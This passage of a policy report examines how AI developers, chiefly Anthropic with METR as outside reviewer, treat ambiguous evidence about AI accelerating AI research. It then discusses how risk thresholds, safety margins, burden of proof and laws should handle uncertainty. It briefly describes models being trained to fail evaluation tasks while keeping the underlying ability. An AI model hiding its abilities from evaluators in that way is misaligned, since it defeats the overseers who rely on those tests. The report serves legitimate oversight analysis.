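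Five of the 16 participants initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered that question, and METR asked Anthropic to correct the statement.

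Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied danger. If three people had misread the question and overstated the model's ability, and three others had misread it and understated that ability, Anthropic would have corrected only the first three. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had only summaries of the conversations. Employees could also see from the survey's title and opening that the company would use it to rule the threshold in or out.

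The conclusion was probably right, but the survey had not established it. METR said that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any credible report that the model had automated a field of research during months of public use.

METR also objected that Anthropic had ruled out only full automation, even though AI could greatly accelerate research while people still chose its direction. For example, a model might carry out every experiment and analysis while a person decided what to study. This criticism later became more important.

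The process was slow compared with the pace of new models. METR began its review on 6 March and published it on 8 May. By then Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, which neither the risk report nor the review covered.

### Two years of progress in one

Version 3.0 set the research threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. Readers asked what this meant, and in April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of progress in AI's overall abilities, not researchers' productivity. Anthropic described this as a wording change that did not significantly affect the substance.

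The two readings give very different answers. Anthropic stated that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From that figure, METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output, under standard economic assumptions and if the code was of equal quality. Others at METR disagree. Even if Kwa is right, doubling each researcher's output does not double the pace of progress, because research also depends on computing power and on waiting for experiments.

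Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated that making staff work four times as fast would make progress about 1.75 times as fast. If the relationship is a power law, the exponent is about 0.4:

progress speed-up ≈ (labour speed-up)^0.4.

Staff would then have to work about 5.6 times as fast to double the pace of progress. In April, Redwood's best guess was that they were working about 1.55 times as fast, which would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.2. By October, employees using the best internal model said in informal polls that they were around 12 times as productive, which would speed up progress by a factor of 2.7. METR considered those polls very weak evidence. Estimates of labour speed-up are therefore consistent with almost any answer, and the case for or against the threshold having been crossed depends mostly on measuring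 progress directly.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report estimated that AI had sped up the company's research by less than a factor of 2. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said AI was making its research significantly faster and writing a large majority of its merged code. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, though with noticeably less conviction than in February, according to rud.is.

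METR later examined the private version of that report and other internal data. Rodriguez's *AI is now building AI twice as fast* reports that Anthropic's private numbers gave a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was therefore literally correct, but if the uncertainty was similar to that of METR's later estimate, the true figure had a close to 50% chance of exceeding 2. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

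METR's main assessment followed on 5 November, after 11 weeks of work with the company's data. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale, and compared the rate of improvement before and after October 2025. The table shows how the published estimates differ.

| Source of the estimate | Speed-up | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August | Below 2 | Public risk report |
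| METR | 1.97 | Anthropic's private numbers |
| Anthropic, September | At least 1.5 | Technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Anthropic, autumn | 1.7 | Technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| METR, November | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Benchmark scores, including unreleased models |
| METR, November | About 2 (plausibly 1.3 to 3) | All the evidence, including interviews |
| Toby Ord, a philosopher | About 1.4 | The same scores, allowing for a one-off jump |

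Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure rose from 1.7 to 1.9 because METR added data from new models that Anthropic had not released. Anyone with data from only public models would have reached a lower figure.

METR measured the speed-up against Anthropic's own progress from March 2024 to October 2025, while the threshold uses the whole field's progress from 2018 to 2024. If the newer baseline was 10% faster than the older one, a speed-up of 1.9 over the newer baseline is about 2.1 over the older one. METR also warned that its estimate could be too high, because Anthropic's early progress may have been unusually slow.

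The cause of the acceleration also matters, because the threshold concerns what a model makes possible. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. One simple reading is that AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, which would make the speed-up from AI alone about 1.7. Applying the same share to the ends of the interval gives 1.4 to 2.4. The best guess is then further below the threshold, but the interval still includes the threshold.

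More time would help less than one might expect. If models arrive at a steady rate, the error in an estimated trend shrinks with roughly the 1.5th power of the period it covers, so two years of data after October 2025 would cut the error by a factor of 2.8 relative to one year. If the estimate stayed at 1.9, the interval would still run from about 1.8 to 2.2, and Anthropic would by then have made another two years of progress at the old rate.

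### A lasting change or a single jump

According to Rodriguez, Ord objects that Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors. Such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. A straight line fitted through scores that include a jump will be steeper, even if progress before and after the jump is no faster than usual.

Figures that Anthropic published earlier in the year allow a rough check. Its models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year on the index, and Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that trend. A year of progress at 1.9 times the old rate is about 26 points. Subtracting the 5.8 points leaves about 20, which is about 1.5 times the old rate and close to Ord's figure.

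The unreleased models are evidence against the idea that the jump explains everything. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi argues that the public models alone are consistent with a single step at Mythos followed by ordinary progress, but that the internal models are not. Even Ord's figure is well above 1 and would mean that Anthropic was making nearly 17 months of progress in a year.

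Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the benchmark scores were the main evidence Anthropic had let METR publish, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR said the unpublished evidence made it take the finding more seriously. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, tested the result against public data, expecting to weaken it, but ended up convinced.

Investigators are less likely to have read their own views into ambiguous data when they find something they did not expect. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and said afterwards that he had been seriously wrong.

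However, the index covers only tasks that a computer can grade, while the threshold covers AI's abilities in general. Ord's figure is reasonable given the public scores, and METR's is reasonable given a larger body of evidence, but an outsider cannot tell how much that extra evidence should count.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic gave METR unusually good access. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and efficiency, and internal surveys and documents, and it interviewed about 15 staff members. In exchange, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept the right to say that information had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on it.

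Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement that Chan and Huamani reproduce, he said the details were redacted because they were commercially sensitive and because publishing exactly what was speeding up the research might help other developers go faster too.

The second reason is serious, because a report about a danger should not increase that danger. But it does not justify showing the evidence to only one outside group. A second group under the same confidentiality rules could test METR's interpretation without revealing anything to competitors. This would be worthwhile because METR says that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure how to interpret the data.

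Anthropic's policy defines a risk report as "significantly redacted" if someone who reads only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with it. The policy requires an outside review of such a report only if the company has determined that a model is past the research threshold. While the result remains ambiguous, seeking a review is voluntary. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have asked for one in August but did not, though METR reviewed parts of the report anyway.

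### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*, the company made its first confidential filing on 1 June 2026, filed the public version on 26 October and amended it on 2 November.

Accounts conflict on what the company then said about its threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, describes an updated filing in which Anthropic said that it might soon reach the threshold with future models. The company had not found that any current model had passed it and was still evaluating the data. Rodriguez writes that in the latest filing Anthropic said it had crossed the threshold, judging by both its next models and its current pace.

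The two accounts may describe different amendments or reflect different readings of the same passage. The difference matters because Anthropic's planned measures are due when it determines that the threshold has been crossed, so a forecast that it will be crossed leaves the company more time. According to both, Anthropic was still working out what to do. It also told investors that it had not always noticed past accelerations promptly and might miss future ones.

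In April Anthropic said it had already launched its planned research projects on defending against the best-equipped attackers, although its policy calls for completing such projects as well as starting them. UA.News reports that the company was considering changing its policy to keep people in control of developing its leading models. McCandlish promised an analysis of where Anthropic stood against its threshold, along with new safety and security measures.

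Amodei had called in September for the whole industry to slow down, and Anthropic later postponed its next training run by about six weeks. At twice the old pace, six weeks equals about twelve weeks of earlier progress. But the company did not attribute the delay to METR's finding. In Zvi's reading of the October filing, Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort, and it expected to lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to build better AI. A company with that plan has a strong commercial reason to interpret an ambiguous speed-up as still below the threshold.

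### Cheap safeguards, delays and revised lines

The burden of each response explains Anthropic's choices better than the width of the uncertainty, which explains little. Anthropic's evidence on biology was at least as unclear as its evidence on research speed, yet it acted on the biology evidence within weeks and was still assessing the research-speed evidence months after its private numbers came close to 2.

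| Uncertain question | Response | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Could Opus 4 help novices make biological weapons? | Filters and tighter security | Security staff and some blocked requests |
| Could Opus 4.6 replace a junior researcher? | A published report on sabotage risk, then a new threshold | Staff time |
| Would releasing Mythos Preview help attackers more than defenders? | Access for selected organisations | Lost sales, of disputed size |
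| Has AI doubled the pace of research? | Outside measurement and a possible change of policy | Staff time and some exposure of secrets |

Developers quickly added safeguards after ambiguous results when the safeguards were narrow and one company could implement them alone. OpenAI's precautionary ratings fit this pattern. When the corresponding safeguard was security against the most capable states, or a pause that rivals might not join, Anthropic changed its commitment before it came due.

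Mythos Preview is the exception, since holding it back may have been expensive and no rule required it. The model had found flaws in real software, so nobody needed an interval to believe it was dangerous. Anthropic's decision in August not to release a still stronger model also came after that demonstration. For biological or research thresholds, such plain evidence is unlikely to appear until some of the harm has happened.

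Organisations sometimes revise a threshold for reasons other than avoiding it. The ability to replace a junior researcher was a poor measure of danger if AI could double the pace of research by assisting people, as METR had warned in May. The new threshold is closer to what people fear. Canada's fisheries department likewise had scientific reasons for lowering its danger threshold for northern cod just before it reopened the fishery. But in both cases, the organisation that set the new threshold would have been restricted by the old one, and was struggling to show that it was on the safe side of it. Outsiders could judge such changes more easily if the organisation also published what the old threshold would have required.

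Four decisions at one company are not enough to prove that price is the cause. Anthropic also discloses more than most developers, and a company that released a model without disclosing an ambiguous result would not appear in the record.

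## How to write a threshold for uncertain evidence

After Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, a test result whose uncertainty interval spanned the threshold no longer required the company to restrict the model, only to publish an assessment. The wording of a threshold can therefore determine what happens to a model even when nobody disputes the measurements.

### Capability or risk

Regulators in other dangerous industries often set limits on risk itself, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung explain in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British regulators treat a nuclear plant's yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. AI developers mostly set limits on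 capability, because they can test it.

A risk threshold has the advantage of addressing harm directly. A developer can use it to compare biological and hacking dangers on one scale, and to set the acceptable level of risk before anyone has an estimate to defend. A capability threshold, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, mainly captures whether harm is possible. It leaves out how many attackers there are and how well society can defend itself, so a model could become more dangerous without crossing the threshold.

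The disadvantage is that risk estimates are much less reliable than test scores. When the middle half of expert forecasts covers a 200-fold range, many plausible risk thresholds will fall inside it. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend setting a risk threshold, using a risk model to find the capability level at which an AI model would exceed it, and then mainly testing for that level. The uncertainty about harm remains, but it now affects where the capability threshold is set, which experts can debate well before a finished model is awaiting release.

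Nobody can simply copy the acceptable level of risk from another industry. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the permitted yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

A threshold stated as a ratio also needs a fixed baseline. Doubling novices' success rate from 5% to 10% adds one success per 20 attempts, while doubling it from 0.01% adds one per 10,000. Some developers use other companies' models as the baseline, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that this could let the total risk climb unnoticed. If each of 20 successive models is 10% more dangerous than the one before it, the last is 6.7 times as dangerous as the original baseline.

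### Which part of the interval must cross the line

Suppose a trial estimates that a model multiplies novices' success by 1.8, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 5.4, and the threshold is 2. If the errors are lognormal, the mean of the plausible values is about 2.1.

The table compares four rules. The last two columns show how often each rule would be wrong if the developer repeated the trial many times. A missed danger here means failing to restrict a model with a true uplift of 4, and a false alarm means restricting a model that gives no help.

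| Figure compared with the threshold of 2 | Value | Decision | Missed dangers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 0.6 | Release | 77% | Under 0.1% |
| Point estimate | 1.8 | Release | 11% | 11% |
| Mean | 2.1 | Restrict | 6% | 17% |
| Upper bound | 5.4 | Restrict | Under 0.1% | 77% |

The point estimate is the easiest figure to explain, but a rule based on it doesn't distinguish a careless study from a careful one. The mean suits a developer who wants to minimise expected harm, if harm rises in proportion to uplift, but the mean depends on the assumed shape of the distribution.

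A lower-bound rule avoids needless restrictions but, like toxicologists' older method, rewards small studies. With this trial, the estimate would have to exceed 6 before the developer had to act. With a smaller trial whose interval extended a factor of ten in each direction, it would have to exceed 20. An upper-bound rule gives the developer a reason to pay for precision, as fisheries buffers do for fishing companies, but it can restrict a model on very little evidence. It would have restricted the models in the 2025 laboratory trial, even though the trial's best estimate was that AI slightly reduced novices' success.

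The choice of rule matters much less when the study produces a narrow interval. If the interval extended only a factor of 1.5 in each direction, the lower-bound and upper-bound rules would each make their more common mistake 8% of the time. These rates exclude sources of error that the interval doesn't account for.

Companies' published thresholds seldom address any of this. Jackson and colleagues found that thresholds for hacking generally work as yes-or-no cut-offs without probabilities. If a policy doesn't specify which figure to compare with the threshold, staff can choose one after seeing the results.

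### Who has to prove what

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid value judgements when they accept a hypothesis. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

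Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists need only report probabilities and can leave the decisions to others. Rudner had already answered that settling on a probability also means judging that the evidence for it is good enough. In 2000 Heather Douglas extended the argument to choices made earlier in a study. Pathologists had counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides of rat livers from a study of dioxin, a toxic chemical, and how they classified borderline cases affected whether the chemical looked dangerous. METR's choice of curve and tasks has a similar effect on a time horizon, so a rule that doesn't specify them leaves its level of caution unsettled.

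The trade-off can be written as a standard of proof, much like the earlier comparison of C with L. Suppose a developer releases a model only if the probability that it is above the threshold is less than q. The developer is then treating a missed danger as

(1 − q)/q

times as bad as a false alarm. If the 95% interval is also a credible interval, an upper-bound rule sets q at 2.5% and makes a missed danger 39 times as bad. Using the point estimate makes the two mistakes equally bad, and a lower-bound rule makes a false alarm 39 times as bad. In the example, the probability that the uplift exceeds 2 is about 43%, so release is the better choice only if a missed danger is less than about 1.35 times as bad as a false alarm. Few people would accept that ratio for biological weapons.

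The developer is poorly placed to choose the ratio, because it receives the revenue from a release while outsiders bear much of the harm. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators should ideally define acceptable risk. US fishery councils already play a similar role.

The case for making developers prove safety is strongest where they control the evidence and the restriction is light. The objection is that restrictions need justification too. According to a post on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, a model that fails a biology test is probably safe, but one that passes may still be unable to help a layperson make a weapon. When a model passes, developers design a harder test and the argument starts again. The post recommends agreeing in advance on a result that would justify very burdensome action.

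The post suggests a trial in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half of them with help from AI mentors. Each participant might get $50,000, a basic laboratory and three months, and would have to find the method and buy the equipment alone. The post acknowledges that this trial would still leave open whether 5% or 50% of participants would have to succeed. One reasonable compromise is to let the burden of proof depend on how restrictive the proposed measure is. The developer would have to show that a narrow filter is unnecessary, but a government that wanted to stop training altogether would have to show that the danger is real.

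### How large the safety margin should be

A developer needs a safety margin partly because models improve between tests and evaluators may not immediately notice that a model has crossed the threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this delay in detection in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*.

They place danger on a scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5, and assume that models advance by one unit per time step. Evaluators report the highest level of danger that their tests have revealed. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance that evaluators have not yet detected the crossing is

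e^(−k(y − 5)),

where y is the true level of danger and k is the sensitivity of the tests. One unit past the threshold, that chance is 14% with sensitive tests (k = 2) and 61% with weak ones (k = 0.5). The average delay before detection is 0.5 steps with the sensitive tests and 1.5 with the weak ones.

Evaluators do much worse if their hardest tests are only slightly beyond the threshold. When Bova and colleagues cut the sensitivity to 0.1 from level 6 upwards, the chance of never detecting the crossing was about 10% in the first case and 40% in the second. When they put the threshold in the poorly tested region, that chance rose above 80%. A developer therefore needs some tests well beyond the threshold. It also needs tests below the threshold, to see the danger approaching and have more time to prepare.

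These numbers are illustrative, and the model assumes that tests never give false alarms. Bova and colleagues also say that it is hard to work out the sensitivity of real evaluations. But the delay can be combined with the pace of progress to give a rough formula for the level at which the developer should act:

trigger = threshold × 2^(−(T/D + lag)).

T is the time between tests plus the time needed to install safeguards, D is the doubling time of the ability, and the lag is the detection delay measured in doublings.

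Suppose the dangerous level is a time horizon of 40 hours, the developer tests every 90 days, and safeguards take 60 days to install. The table treats one of Bova's steps as one doubling and uses METR's recent doubling times.

| Quality of the tests | Trigger if horizons double every 131 days | Trigger if they double every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive (lag of 0.5) | 12.8 hours | 8.8 hours |
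| Weak (lag of 1.5) | 6.4 hours | 4.4 hours |

Better tests double the level at which the developer must act. Testing every 45 days would raise it by another 27% to 42%. A developer that wants to release more capable models can therefore raise the level by testing more often or more thoroughly, which is easier to justify than arguing for a smaller margin.

Margins can also become far too large if a drafter adds a separate one for every worry. Adding one for the sampling error in METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 would cut each trigger in the table by nearly two-thirds, to between 1.5 and 4.5 hours. OpenAI's o3 would have reached the lowest of these, though nobody thinks that 2025 model was close to a 40-hour horizon. It is better to choose one acceptable probability of acting too late and calculate the whole margin from that.

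That probability should depend on the harm. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin when the harm is more serious and less reversible. The Dutch nuclear industry has a limit of this kind, under which an accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times less likely.

### What to do in between

A developer with a single threshold has no guidance on a model that might be just above or just below it. Many industries use two thresholds. Between them, companies must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. In Britain the test is whether the cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Critics call the principle vague, and it can lead to excessive caution, but it keeps a small difference in an estimate from deciding between no action and a ban.

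An AI developer could use different parts of the interval to trigger different measures. For the trial with a threshold of 2, the rule might look like this:

| Result | Required response |
|---|---|
| Upper bound below 2 | No new restriction until the result expires |
| Interval includes 2, estimate below it | Filters on dangerous requests, no publication of weights, and a better study by a set date |
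| Interval includes 2, estimate above it | The same measures, limited access, and an outside review |
| Lower bound above 2 | No release until the developer has shown that stronger safeguards work |

With an interval as wide as the one in the example, the rule would require filters about 77% of the time for a model that gives no help, but the developer would have to withhold that model less than 0.1% of the time. The rule would allow release without filters less than 0.1% of the time for a model with a true uplift of 4. Mistakes would still happen, but the common ones would do little harm if the filters work.

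Each result also needs an expiry date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that the findings lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. For a capability test, those assumptions might include the tools available to users and the absence of further training. An expiry date helps guard against changes that nobody notices. If an ability doubles every 89 to 131 days, a score at half the threshold should reassure people for about three to four months.

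Requiring a better study stops a developer from staying in the intermediate zone indefinitely. The rule should name the study, the deadline and the consequence of missing it. Tightening restrictions when the deadline passes gives the developer a reason to finish, whereas loosening them would reward delay. Bova and colleagues suggest registering predictions before new tests, including the results evaluators would expect if their current estimates were biased. The deadline has to be realistic, because a large laboratory trial could take a year. A smaller study of an intermediate step may be the best evidence available in time.

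### What the laws require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more explicit about uncertainty than any other current rules. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its fourth commitment, as set out by artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies must specify what risk is acceptable and use that to decide whether to proceed with a model. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* adds that companies must define measurable risk tiers in terms of capability beforehand, so that they can't simply use their discretion around release.

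The Code also requires a safety margin. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the margin should allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, weaknesses in the assessment (such as failing to draw out an ability), and users getting round safeguards. The first two correspond roughly to the growth and detection lag in the formula above, but a developer would need to add an allowance for failed safeguards.

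The Code does not specify the size of the margin or which part of the interval must stay below the threshold. Companies can express a risk as a probability distribution, but they can also use a word such as "moderate", which has no interval. The Code's clearest statement about the burden of proof concerns methods. In the text reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), companies recognise that they will often need at least state-of-the-art measures "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" with less advanced ones.

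California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch" and focused on transparency, so Jackson and colleagues seem to overstate the law when they describe it as requiring measurable thresholds that automatically trigger safeguards. The treatment of an ambiguous result therefore depends on what each developer writes in its framework.

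New York moved closer to this model when it amended its RAISE Act in March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment replaced the required safety and security protocol with a published framework describing how the developer handles thresholds. The law takes effect in January 2027. Developers will have to review their frameworks at least once a year, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A yearly review is useful for a policy, but a year is much too long to keep relying on a test result.

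Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires annual independent audits of large developers starting in 2028. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own rule for ambiguous results, but only if the company has written one.

These laws could even encourage vagueness. California can fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, and a developer is less likely to violate a promise to act on a "significant" increase in risk than a promise to act when an upper bound exceeds 2. METR (2025), a template framework that combines the European and Californian requirements, includes "appropriate safety margins" in its standards for testing, but companies still have to decide what "appropriate" means.

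### Objections to thresholds

One objection is that companies can reinterpret a threshold when they reach it. Jackson and colleagues found that many hacking thresholds rely on words such as "meaningful" and "material", which companies do not define. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%, and every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Some commitments had weakened without clear justification.

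The scores reflect written commitments, not what companies do, and some of the same researchers helped write the proposal that the benchmark came from. But much of the vagueness is avoidable, because Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. A few companies have been more specific. Magic, an AI start-up, set a threshold at a tenfold reduction in the cost of certain cyberattacks. OpenAI once proposed a threshold at more than double the productivity of people carrying out cyber operations, but later removed it.

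A precise numerical threshold is harder to reinterpret than a vague one, but developers can game it more easily. If the rule uses the point estimate and a developer runs the earlier trial three times but reports only the lowest result, the chance of missing a model with a true uplift of 4 rises from 11% to 29%. Registering every trial in advance would prevent this. Developers can also learn which tasks a test contains and train a model to fail them without removing the underlying ability. To counter this, evaluators can publish the threshold but keep the tasks secret, and use several different tests.

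Koessler and colleagues warn that a risk threshold gives companies a reason to produce low risk estimates, which are easy to defend when the evidence is weak. They suggest asking different assessors about different steps, such as acquiring a biological agent and releasing it, so that no assessor can easily adjust an answer to reach a particular total.

Outside assessors are a more general remedy. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, a 2024 expert survey, found that 62% to 87% of respondents, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before release would reduce it, and 98% thought such audits were technically feasible.

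Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for AI audits. They recommend the first, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for leading AI systems. They want the most advanced companies to reach the second soon, which would give auditors more non-public information and make them less dependent on the company's statements. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, and only the fourth would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company.

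An assessor's independence also depends on the terms of the arrangement. Ziosi and colleagues describe early audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope and could sometimes block publication of bad results. Proposed remedies include pooled funding, a list of auditors that a regulator assigns in rotation, and a legal right to publish critical findings. These would make it harder for a company to resolve every doubt in its own favour, though they would not make an ambiguous result clear.

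Another objection, which Anthropic raised against pausing alone, is that one company's restraint may only shift the risk to its rivals. But Koessler and colleagues point out that if companies count the models they expect from rivals as part of the existing risk, each can behave recklessly because it expects the others to. A common threshold set by law would largely remove that excuse within one market, though current laws mostly let each company choose its own.

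Some people would rely less on thresholds and more on a full account of a model's risks. Anthropic's current policy has moved in this direction. A related approach is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety cases suit ambiguous evidence better than a single score does, because whoever writes one can weigh several tests together, explain where they conflict, and consider safeguards as well as abilities. But Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases come from mature technologies and may create false confidence when many of the risks are unknown.

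A company that writes such a report after seeing the results can also adjust its standard to fit them, which a threshold is meant to prevent. Koessler and colleagues' recommendations allow a company to use both. Crossing a risk threshold could oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further tests with outside evaluators, without automatically deciding whether it may release the model.
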